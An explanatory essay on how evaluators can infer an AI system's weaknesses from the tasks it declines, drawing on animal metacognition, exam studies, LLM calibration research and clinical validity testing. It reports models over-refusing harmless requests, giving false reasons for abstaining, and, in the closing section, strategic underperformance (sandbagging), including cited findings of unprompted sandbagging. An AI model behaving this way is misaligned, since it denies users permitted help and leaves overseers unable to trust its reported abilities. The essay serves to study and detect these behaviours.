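Psychologists who study animals have worked on this inference for decades, because an animal can't report that it is unsure. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) reviews the main experiments, starting with a 1995 study by Smith and colleagues. A bottlenose dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if it was exactly 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower. Pressing a third paddle replaced the trial with a very easy one. The dolphin rarely used the third paddle for low tones and used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where it made the most mistakes.

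The dolphin may have known when it was unsure, but it could simply have learned to avoid tones just below 2,100 Hz because they had often gone unrewarded. Hampton suggests moving the whole test to a new range, with 3,100 Hz as the target. A dolphin that was responding to its own uncertainty should decline the hard trials there at once, while one that had learned to avoid certain tones would first have to learn which new ones to avoid.

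Hampton's own 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys dealt with this objection better. *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Templer, 2009) describes the design. A monkey saw an image on a touchscreen, waited, and was then tested on picking the same image out of four. On two-thirds of trials, it could decline the test after the wait for a guaranteed but less appealing reward. On the other third, it had to take the test. The monkeys were significantly more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take.

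That comparison also shows how well an animal would have done on the tests it declined. If forced trials are a random sample, their accuracy F is a mixture of accuracy on the tests the animal would accept, C, and accuracy on those it would decline, D. If it declines a share d, then:

F = (1 − d) × C + d × D

Suppose a monkey gets 70% right when forced to take a test and 85% right when it chooses to, and declines 30% of the tests. D, its accuracy on the tests it would decline, is then 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four images. The same calculation works for an AI system. Its advantage over forcing the system to do tasks it has already declined is that the system never has to reverse a decision.

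The gap between chosen and forced accuracy, C − F, equals d × (C − D), where d is the share of tasks the system declines and D is its accuracy on those tasks when forced to attempt them. A system that seldom declines will therefore show a small gap even if it declines exactly the right tasks. For example, if it gets 70% right when forced and declines only 5% of tasks, all of which it would fail, its chosen accuracy is just under 74%. A small gap is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge unless the system declines often.

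Hampton lists three ways in which an animal could decline the right tests without consulting its own memory or uncertainty. Each has a plausible counterpart in a language model:

| Explanation | How researchers test it in animals | Possible version for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The animal has learned which stimuli or conditions go badly | Change them | Change the topic, length or format of the questions |
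| It notices its own hesitation | Offer the choice before the test appears | Ask for the choice before the model starts reasoning |
| With no strong urge to answer, it drifts to the other option | Separate the choice from the answer | Ask for the choice first and the answer in a later message |

The 2001 experiment used new images every day and let the monkeys choose whether to take each test before it appeared. On some trials they saw no image, and they overwhelmingly declined the test that followed. They also declined more often after longer waits. Hampton tentatively concludes that they were probably consulting their memory. Templer later found a similar pattern in six monkeys that had to remember which of four places held food. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2025) write in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that there is now strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories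 accurately.

How a system picks its tasks determines what its choices reveal. Hampton gives the example of a friend who asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. If you were a psychologist, you would be confident that you could, but so would your friend, who knows your job and what six-year-olds ask. Similarly, if a model declines questions because they look difficult, it is making a prediction that anyone could make by reading them. Its choices then reveal which questions are hard in general but nothing about its own peculiar weaknesses, which are most important for a capability profile.

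In a 1998 experiment by Smith and colleagues, monkeys saw a list of four shapes and then could either judge whether another shape had been on it or decline the trial. A monkey called Baker declined most often when the shape had not been on the list. He was quite accurate when he did answer, so his choices would have misled an observer about his weaknesses. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on those trials, since he may have taken his own slowness as a sign of difficulty.

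### Scoring an exam without reading the answers

In some exams, students' answers add little to what their choice of questions already reveals. In *Choosing*, Thissen and Wainer (1992) considered exams that let students pick some of their questions. They found that a student's choices alone could give a measure of proficiency that "may be as reliable" as ordinary marking. They also recommended that students record their choices before answering, so that examiners would learn something even about students who then wrote nothing.

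Suppose 70% of strong students pick the first question in a pair, but only 40% of weak students do. One such choice is little evidence of skill, because strong students are only 1.75 times as likely to make it. But strong students are about 16 times as likely to make the same kind of choice in all of five independent pairs. The examiner can learn which choices go with which level of skill from earlier students whose answers were marked, without assuming that students judge their chances well.

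Reliability here means consistency, so a reliable measure can still pick up something other than proficiency. When Powers and Bennett let graduate school applicants choose questions, the applicants' preferences differed by gender, ethnicity and undergraduate subject as well as by ability. A score based on choices could therefore partly reflect what someone had studied. Students also choose imperfectly. Two years later, Wainer and Thissen concluded that letting people choose doesn't bring out their best performance.

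To score AI systems this way, an evaluator would first need many systems whose choices and abilities were both known. A new model from a company that trains its models differently might choose differently for reasons unrelated to skill. The method would also stop working once developers knew about it, because training a model to pick the questions that strong models pick is much easier than making it strong.

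### Do language models know what they can do?

Language models can partly predict which tasks they will fail, but they greatly overestimate how often they will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher estimates, on average, to the tasks they went on to solve. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't, although the Claude models did improve.

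More experience with a task didn't reliably make the models better at predicting whether they would succeed. In another experiment, the models tried to fix bugs in real software and updated their estimates after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. An agent like this is unlikely to abandon a job that is going badly.

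Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, found the same overconfidence in tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands to a computer, such as configuring a server. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, with two small models on two benchmarks:

| Model | TBLite: actual success | Overestimate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual success | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
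| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

Adding the two TBLite columns shows that Qwen3.5-9B predicted success about 80% of the time and Tmax-9B about 77%. Tmax-9B is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B and solves many more tasks, so ranking the two models by their confidence would put the weaker one first.

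Two of the tasks show the difference between a weakness that a model predicts and one that it doesn't. Qwen3.5-9B solved mlflow-register once in 32 attempts and had predicted an 18% chance of success, so it would probably have declined the task if failure were penalised. It failed all 32 attempts at token-auth-websocket, but had predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 also predicted 88% for that task and solved it 26 times. Although Qwen3.5-9B had predicted that it would probably fail mlflow-register, it later rated 31 of its 32 attempts at the task as successes.

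Models' ratings of their own skill may be even less accurate for whole subjects than for single tasks. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, had four older models predict missing facts in tables of data, such as survey responses or medical records. A model's rating of its own skill, based on a description of the task, was a comparatively poor guide to its performance. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks that used the same data. Adjusting for how predictable each fact was raised the share between datasets to only 53%. A model that avoids medical data because it rates itself as bad at medicine may therefore be avoiding many tasks it could do.

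Some tests of self-knowledge also reward ability. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *AwarenessBench* that most of the 18 models they tested fell well short of people in metacognition and self-awareness. One part of their benchmark gives credit when a model answers correctly and claims to know, or answers wrongly and admits that it doesn't know. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims to know would score 90% on that part, although its claims would contain no information about which answers were wrong.

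### Do they act on their estimates?

Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for correct code and losing $1 for incorrect code. Each model was able to do half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while choosing perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

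The models' decisions closely followed their stated estimates. A simple rule, accepting above a certain estimate and declining below it, correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. The models' profits were often poor because their estimates were too high.

The level was also higher than maximizing average profit would require. A model maximizing average profit would accept any contract with a better than even chance of success. All the models were risk-averse, meaning they weighted losing a dollar more heavily than gaining one.

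Risk aversion can hide overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept about half of the contracts, the ideal share, while still predicting that it would succeed on more than half. A model that overestimates its chances by 20 points and accepts only when its predicted chance of success is above 70% makes the same choices as an accurate model that accepts above 50%, so attempt rate alone can't distinguish the two.

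Two features of the experiment may make the link between estimates and choices look stronger than it is. The models had to write down their chance of success immediately before deciding whether to attempt a task, and a model that has just written "30%" may decline simply to be consistent. Also, on almost all the tasks, the models in the original group had either all succeeded or all failed, so a model could choose well by judging how hard a task looked, without knowing anything specific about its own abilities.

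In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted the animal experiments to avoid relying on stated estimates. Each model first answered a set of difficult science or trivia questions, which served as forced trials. It then saw the same questions in a game where it could answer each one or hand it to a teammate. The aim was for the two of them to get as many right as possible. Before the game, the model saw how the teammate had done on 50 other questions.

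Ackerman then tested whether models tended to keep the questions they had previously answered correctly, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many did, but the tendency was weak. The highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, so past success explained at most about 9% of the remaining variation in a model's choices.

Part of the problem was that the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Among models that reveal the probabilities of their possible answers, a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one only 50% to 75% of the time. Ackerman also compared this confidence with the models' choices to answer or delegate. The correlation reached nearly 0.5, so the models acted on this weak signal only some of the time. The correlation weakened but generally persisted when the models had to choose before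 giving any answer, so a simple competition between answering and delegating can't explain all of it.

Visible signs of difficulty often influenced the models' choices as much as confidence did, and these signs could be misleading. Nearly 30% of the features that made models more likely to delegate a question were associated with questions they were better at. Several models, for example, were like Baker in avoiding something they were good at. They delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those.

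Even so, the models' choices in the game were more informative than their stated confidence. When Ackerman asked models directly how confident they were, their answers depended more on visible signs of difficulty than their choices did, and usually less on their underlying confidence.

The newest models in Ackerman's study date from August 2025, and none of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models tended to do better in Ackerman's game, so current ones may choose more accurately. But Suvarna and colleagues' results show that a strong model can still overestimate itself.

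### Believed weaknesses and real ones

At best, then, a system's choices reveal what it believes about its abilities. This invented system attempts a task if it thinks it has at least an even chance:

| Task | Actual success | Success it expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tables | 90% | 95% | Attempts |
| Reading charts | 30% | 35% | Declines |
| Reading maps | 30% | 80% | Attempts |
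| Reading handwriting | 70% | 40% | Declines |

The tasks a system avoids reflect its estimate of its own abilities, which can be wrong. Suppose a system reads handwriting well but reads charts and maps equally badly, and it avoids charts and handwriting but attempts maps with confidence. An evaluator who treated every avoided task as a weakness would be right about charts, but would wrongly include handwriting and miss maps.

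The more overconfident a system is, the more of its weaknesses will be like maps, which it attempts despite being bad at them. This makes avoidance a worse guide to what it does badly, but it also gives the evaluator answers to mark, which a system with accurate beliefs about its abilities would not have produced. However, a user who has noticed that the system declines charts may reasonably conclude that it knows its limits and trust it with maps without checking its answers.

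Overconfidence does less damage if it affects all tasks equally. A system that overestimates its chance of success by 20 points on every task still ranks its tasks correctly, and a higher penalty for errors will make it decline the worst ones first. But a higher penalty can't correct the order if the system confuses its strong tasks with its weak ones. The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment earned more with experience mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling good contracts from bad ones.

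### Reasons other than skill

Training can make a model prefer answering or declining, regardless of how likely it thinks it is to be right. In Ackerman's game, OpenAI's models leaned towards answering in all but one comparison, and GPT-5 leaned the furthest. Grok 3 leaned the other way and gave questions to a teammate that had got only 5 out of 50 right, sometimes while stating the answer it would have given. Ackerman suspects that the companies' training methods shape these tendencies. An evaluator who compared GPT-5 and Grok 3 by what they declined would be measuring these tendencies as well as ability.

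Effort is another possible reason for avoiding a task. Subias and colleagues note that gorillas sometimes behave slightly differently from other great apes in tests of metacognition, possibly because they are more sensitive to physical effort or more confident. An AI agent that avoids long jobs would be similarly hard to interpret. It might expect to fail them, or its training might have rewarded finishing quickly. Barkan's contracts and Ackerman's questions can't separate these explanations, because every task in them took a single short response.

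A model may also lean towards subjects that its training favoured, just as a history student may pick the question on the period she enjoys. Ackerman's analysis included topic among the visible features that could influence a model's choice, but a link between topic and choice doesn't show whether the choice reflects a preference for the topic or an expectation that the task will be easy.

Wording can change a choice without changing the task. Barkan and colleagues told their models that some contracts were very challenging and that they should decline any they weren't confident about, which could explain some of the risk aversion they measured. Small changes in context also matter. When the models in Ackerman's game kept a question, their answer differed from their original answer nearly 30% of the time. An evaluator should therefore offer each choice several times in different words before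 concluding that a system avoids something.

### Changing the payoff and keeping the task

An evaluator can separate these reasons by changing what a system gains or loses while keeping the task the same. Ackerman's game did this by varying the teammate's accuracy. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, so their choices responded to the payoff. But some hardly delegated even when the teammate had got every question right. Confidence in their own answers can't justify that, because no model can expect to do better than a teammate with a perfect record. The remaining explanations are a preference for answering or a failure to use the information about the teammate.

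A more precise version would offer the system a choice between the task and a gamble with stated odds. Winning the gamble earns the same reward R as succeeding at the task, and losing it costs the same penalty L as failing. The evaluator raises the odds of the gamble until the system switches to it. If p is the chance of success the system expects, and k is how much it likes the task for other reasons (in points, and negative for dislike), it should switch when the chance of winning, q, reaches:

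q = p + k / (R + L)

The last term shrinks as the stakes grow. Raising the stakes should therefore weaken the effect of a dislike and leave the effect of a low expected chance unchanged. Here are two tasks that look the same when the stakes are low:

| Task | Switches at, with 5 points to win or lose | Switches at, with 50 points to win or lose | Expected chance of success | Liking for the task |
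|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Long spreadsheets | 30% | 84% | 90% | −6 points |

At low stakes, the system would choose a gamble with a 40% chance of winning over either task. At high stakes, it would still choose the gamble over the chart but would take the spreadsheet over the gamble, so it expects to fail at the chart and merely dislikes the spreadsheet. Risk aversion matters less here than in a choice between a task and a safe option, because the task and the gamble carry the same possible gains and losses.

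The method works only if the points influence the system's choices. An evaluator can check this by offering two gambles that have different odds and involve no task. If the system doesn't reliably pick the better gamble, it isn't weighing the payoffs, and its switching points are uninformative. Higher stakes, like a higher penalty for errors, may also make a system work more carefully. Longer reasoning on the high-stakes trials would be a sign of this.

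Even a well-measured expectation can be wrong, so the evaluator has to compare it with the system's results. If the system expects to succeed on 30% of charts and succeeds on 30% of forced trials, its expectation is accurate and the weakness is real. If it succeeds on 80% of them, it avoided charts because its expectation was too low, and telling it how well it did may be enough to change its choices. The system will usually have already attempted the tasks it expects to do well on, so for those the evaluator can concentrate on marking the answers carefully.

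## What refusals reveal

When a system picks one task over another, an evaluator has to work out why. A refusal often comes with a reason, such as "I can't read this image" or "I can't help with medical matters". This seems easier to interpret, but the same reply can have several causes, and only some of them are weaknesses. A chatbot might decline to read the dose on a photographed box of tablets for any of these reasons:

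| Cause | What happened | What it implies about reading labels |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't do the task | It can't make out small print | A weakness |
| It is uncertain | It can't tell whether the dose is 10 mg or 16 mg | A possible weakness, at least on this label |
| Its training taught it to decline | It turns down anything medical | Nothing |
| It judges the task unanswerable | It thinks the photo doesn't show the dose | Nothing if it is right, a weakness if it has overlooked the dose |

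### "Cannot" and "should not"

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" refusals include those based on law, privacy, explicit content or a developer's instructions. "Cannot" refusals cover the other three causes in the table. Some come from a missing skill or a missing channel, such as being unable to produce images. Others come from gaps in what the model knows, or from a question with a false premise or missing details.

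A model may refuse a request that it is both unable and unwilling to fulfill. If someone asks a text-only model for a graphic image, it can't make one and would decline even if it could. Its reply may mention only one of these reasons, so an evaluator who reads "I can't generate images" would wrongly expect the model to comply once the developer adds an image tool.

People also find refusals hard to classify. Four annotators independently labelled 501 refusals from public training data. They all agreed on a single category in 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they chose four or more different categories between them. The sample deliberately included unusual cases, so ordinary refusals may be easier to classify. But many of the refusals gave no reason, so the annotators had to guess it from the request.

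Even when a model gives a clear reason for refusing, that reason may reveal nothing about its ability. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. Of the responses that didn't comply, 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% claimed inability. A model that objects on ethical grounds may also be unable to do the task, and its reply wouldn't show this. Some models also announced a refusal and then did the task, or agreed and then didn't do it, so Li and colleagues classified each response by what it delivered.

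A model can also give the wrong reason for correctly declining a question. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could answer from a document and introduced one of six kinds of flaw, such as a contradiction or a missing fact. The models had to answer or give a code for the flaw. GPT-4o rarely missed a serious flaw, but it named the right kind only 54.1% of the time. Picking among the six codes at random would be right about 17% of the time, so its reasons carried some information. It also declined more than 60% of the questions whose flaw was minor enough for a careful reader to resolve.

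### The "Unknown" experiment

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested whether models decline questions they could answer. They gave three models 1,000 logic questions, half from an artificial set called FLD and half from FOLIO, which uses ordinary language. Each question listed some facts and asked whether a statement was true or false. Every statement was one or the other. The researchers then repeated the test with a third option, "Unknown" or "Uncertain":

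| Model | Questions | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with three | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average, the models chose the third option 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Their choices depended on the question, since they picked that option for 85.1% of a separate set of questions that the facts actually left open.

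The researchers then returned to the questions on which the models had abstained and made them choose true or false. The models got 66.1% right, where guessing would give 50%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

success when forced = k + (1 − k)/2

With 66.1% success, k is about 32%. Out of every 100 abstentions, the models knew about 32 answers and would have guessed 34 correctly and 34 incorrectly. About a third of the abstentions therefore hid an ability, and the rest were on questions the models couldn't reliably answer.

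Forced accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%, depending on the model and the question set. It was lowest for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where the model had abstained most. The model had been right on about 76% of the FLD questions it chose to answer, so its abstentions there mostly reflected a real weakness.

In the forced trials, the models also got instructions to pay more attention and permission to reason out the answer. This help doesn't seem to have mattered much, since combining the forced answers with the ones the models had already given brings overall accuracy to about 82%, compared with 79% in the original two-option test.

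In a separate follow-up, Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because the question was too difficult for them or because it was objectively unanswerable. Depending on the model and question set, the models said the question was unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases. This was always false, since every question had an answer. An evaluator who accepted the explanation would have discarded sound questions and missed the models' failures on them.

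A model that gives a false reason for refusing may still believe it. In these puzzles, "Unknown" meant that the facts didn't settle the matter, which a model would conclude if it looked for a proof and didn't find one. On one question, GPT-5.4-nano built a five-step proof when it had two answer options. With three, it overlooked the chain of facts it needed and concluded that nobody could derive the statement. When it later blamed the question, it was repeating that mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models knew the answers and concealed them.

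It is also unclear what triggered the abstentions. Ling and colleagues attribute them to the presence of an extra option, regardless of its wording, because replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" had almost the same effect. But they still asked the models whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined", so "Triangular" was the only label left for "undetermined". When they added "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions, whose instructions didn't mention that possibility, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, so the instruction may matter more than the option. The models also ran on a partner company's computers and performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact figures may not apply to the public versions.

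### Questions with and without an answer

Models also make the opposite mistake and answer questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the owner hasn't mentioned its weight. It compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention on these questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises.

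The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. Li and Gu saw a similar mismatch between reasoning and answers before they trained their models to abstain. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. A fall in refusals after an update may therefore mean that a system now answers despite its doubts, not that it has fewer weaknesses. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old.

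An evaluator can separate good judgement from a general habit of abstaining by asking each question in two versions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in October 2026 with 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. One version offered the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Abstaining in the first version is a false abstention, and picking a wrong answer in the second is a false commitment.

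Here are five of the eight models. The last column is an estimate worked out from the study's other scores.

| Model | False abstention | False commitment | Rise in abstention when the right answer is gone | Accuracy when it answers and the right answer is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% | 11.1 points | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% | 2.5 points | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% | 10.8 points | 70% |
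| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% | 3.9 points | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% | 1.9 points | 58% |

Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 51.0% of questions with no right option, but it abstained almost as often when the right answer was there. Its higher rate therefore doesn't show that it was more careful than Fable 5.1, which abstained on 46.9% of the questions with no right option. After the researchers corrected for testing eight models, only Astra and Fable 5.1 abstained clearly more often when the right answer was missing.

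"False abstention" is a harsh name for some of these responses, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell that the right option is listed, so abstaining may be sensible. Astra abstained on most questions but was right on about nine in ten of those it answered. Only trials that force it to answer could show how many of its abstentions were needless.

The models' responses to the second version are more worrying. Sol picked the right answer to about 58% of the questions when it was among the options, but abstained on only 2% when it wasn't. It seems to choose the best option without checking whether that option is good enough. A correct multiple-choice answer from such a system is weak evidence that it could have produced the answer without seeing the options.

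Language models wrote and screened the questions, and no Arctic specialist checked them, so some may have no right answer or more than one. The study also used a single prompt.

### Testing the skill behind a trained refusal

A different kind of pair helps when training may have caused the refusal. The evaluator sets a harmless task that needs the same skill and compares the results. If a chatbot won't read the labels on boxes of tablets, for example, the evaluator can ask it to read the labels on jam jars, with equally small print and photographed in the same light. If it reads 46 of 50 jars correctly (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%), poor label reading is unlikely to explain its refusals. If it reads only 15 correctly, a weakness has been hidden behind the refusals.

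The comparison works only if the two tasks are equally hard. An evaluator can check this with another system that attempts both. If that system reads jars much better than boxes, the tasks are poorly matched and the evaluator needs to revise the pairs.

Benchmarks for AI agents use this method because incapable agents can look safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested agents that operate phones. When the researchers withheld the screenshots, the agents could no longer see what they were doing. They looked safer because unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% of cases, but cases in which they did nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

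*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, gives each risky task a harmless "capability twin" and excludes the pair if the agent fails the twin. It checks only whether the agent completed the twin, so the failure could itself be an unnecessary refusal. *AgentBoundary* (2026) uses two harmless versions. The easy version has no warning signs and tests competence. The other keeps details that look risky but adds something that makes the job acceptable, such as permission from the owner. Together with the risky task, they can produce these patterns:

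| Easy harmless version | Risky-looking harmless version | Risky task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Declines | It has the shared skill and declines because of the risk |
| Succeeds | Declines | Declines | It has the shared skill but reacts to warning signs |
| Tries and fails | Tries and fails | Declines | It lacks the shared skill, and the refusal hides this |
| Declines | Declines | Declines | Unclear without other wordings or forced trials |

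A harmless task that uses the same skill as a refused task can test that skill, but not any special knowledge the refused task also needs. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that declined to analyse topics sensitive for its provider but readily did the same kind of analysis on other topics. The paper favours the view that the model had learned to withhold such analysis, but it also considers whether the model lacked information about the sensitive topics, which its success on other topics can't rule out.

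Another approach is to keep the topic but change the task. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) asked four Chinese models to classify the same political material they refused to act on. A correct classification would show that a model understood the material, but not that it could carry out the request.

### Refusing because of a word

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

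Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that a model tended to refuse and replaced one suspect word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Across eight models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points, so rewording alone wasn't the cause. Because the synonyms left the task the same, the refusals they removed can't have come from a missing skill.

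Adding a word had an even larger effect. Zhang and colleagues took 20 harmless requests that a model almost never refused and added an unrelated sexual or violent term to the end. This raised refusals by 37 points more than adding a neutral word did. It is weaker evidence of over-refusal, because the model nearly always treated the extra word as part of the request, which made the request look different. The eight models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the largest current systems may react less to single words. The words that triggered refusals also differed between models, so a rewording that works on one may not work on another.

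Some refusals depend on the topic instead. The model in the "learned incapacity" paper kept declining when the researchers paraphrased their questions. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with propaganda, found that Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. To see whether the Chinese models were detecting harm or avoiding politics, it added 50 factual claims critical of China's government. Ten of the 19 models tested treated these claims much like other political topics, but the benchmark attributes part of the apparent caution of two Chinese companies' models to political censorship.

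### What to record in a profile

A refusal rate shows how often users will go without an answer and how many results are missing from each task area. It doesn't measure ability, and it depends on what the evaluator counts as a refusal. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, the Chinese models rarely refused outright in Chinese but often redirected the user or hedged heavily. These deflections made up 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting only explicit refusals would have missed them, so the profile should state both the rate and which responses were counted.

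Rewording questions helps to separate refusals caused by phrasing from other refusals. Suppose a system declines 40 of 100 chart questions, but only 15 after one word is changed. If 20 of the 25 new answers are right, the original refusals were mostly hiding an ability, and if only 5 are right, they were mostly hiding a weakness. The remaining 15 refusals could reflect the topic, a persistent habit of refusing or a real inability, and the evaluator still needs a harmless paired task or a forced trial to tell which.

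The reason a system gives for refusing is most useful for choosing the next test. If the system cites missing information, the evaluator can check whether the question contains it. If it reports that it can't see the image, a very simple image will show whether it can see any. If it cites a rule, a harmless paired task is the better test. The evaluator should weigh the system's reasons by how often they are right. Planting known faults in some questions, as Muhamed and colleagues did, is a way to measure this.

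## Telling a missing ability from deliberate underperformance

When a system refuses a task, the evaluator can see that a result is missing, but when it holds back without refusing, its wrong answers look just like those of a system that lacks the ability. An evaluator who takes them at face value will record a weakness where there may be a strength. Clinicians run the same risk with patients who don't try. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* warns that clinicians who overlook this lack of effort may blame low scores on cognitive impairment and choose treatments that are useless or even harmful.

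Most of the evidence that AI systems can deliberately underperform comes from experiments that told or trained them to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but found no evidence that they tried to spontaneously. However, Meinke and colleagues reported in 2024 that some leading models underperformed strategically without being told to, in specially constructed scenarios.

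### Scoring worse than guessing

Clinical neuropsychologists check for held-back ability with symptom validity tests, which many now call performance validity tests. In a simple version, the examiner shows a patient some pictures, then shows each one again beside a new picture and asks which is familiar. A patient who remembers nothing has to guess and should get about half right. On n questions, the chance that a guesser gets k or fewer right is:

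P(k or fewer) = [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. On 100 questions, a guesser has an 18% chance of scoring 45 or lower, a 3% chance of 40 or lower, and a 0.2% chance of 35 or lower. A patient who scores 35 has probably recognised many of the right pictures and avoided them.

The score also gives a minimum for what the patient knew. Suppose the patient knows and avoids a share a of the answers, knows and gives a share b, and guesses the rest:

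share right = b + (1 − a − b)/2

If the patient answers 35% correctly, a must be 30 points larger than b, so the patient knew at least 30 of the 100 answers. Allowing for luck, that minimum could be as low as about 11.

A score below chance doesn't show why a patient avoided the right answers. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) accepts that such a score implies the patient meant to answer wrongly, but not that it proves malingering (faking for some outside gain).

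Even intent is less certain with AI systems, because guessing gives 50% only if nothing in the questions favors wrong answers. This is true of picture pairs but not of many AI test questions. For example, one version of Kelly and colleagues' spatial puzzles led most of the models to wrong answers. An evaluator looking for held-back knowledge should therefore avoid trick questions.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

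Many people who fake a problem don't score below chance on forced-choice tests. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies, using below-chance scores to identify faking catches 40% to 60% of fakers and clears about 95% of genuine cases.

Clinicians can catch more fakers by using a test so easy that even people with severe impairments usually do well, and setting the pass mark far above chance. On one memory test that the Institute of Medicine describes, more than 92% of ordinary people get every item right. But the higher pass mark also causes more false alarms. Between 11% and 30% of people with conditions such as epilepsy, schizophrenia or multiple sclerosis fall below standard pass marks without any known reason to fake.

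Suppose 10% of the people taking a test are holding back. The table shows how a result changes the probability that a given person is one of them. The first row uses the middle of the range from Orthey and colleagues, and the second uses averages from a review of 47 studies that the Institute of Medicine cites.

| Criterion | Fakers it catches | Genuine cases it clears | Probability of holding back after a fail | After a pass |
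|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below chance | 50% | 95% | 53% | 6% |
| Below a higher pass mark | 69% | 90% | 43% | 4% |

Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (2021) conclude in the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology's consensus statement on validity assessment that failing a validity test can confirm invalid performance, but passing one may not rule it out. Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues object in *Experts' failure to consider the negative predictive power of symptom validity tests* that a pass should still reduce suspicion. The table supports both views because a pass cuts the probability of invalid performance by about half or more but doesn't eliminate it.

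A fail is strong evidence of deliberate underperformance when the score is very low. A guesser scores 35 or lower out of 100 in about two tests per thousand. If one in five people who hold back scores that low, such a score raises the probability of deliberate underperformance from 10% to 93%. If the starting probability is 1%, the score raises it to only 53%, but a second score that low, on new questions, would raise it to about 99%. A low starting probability seems reasonable for AI systems because the evidence that they underperform spontaneously is limited.

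### Why clinicians use several tests

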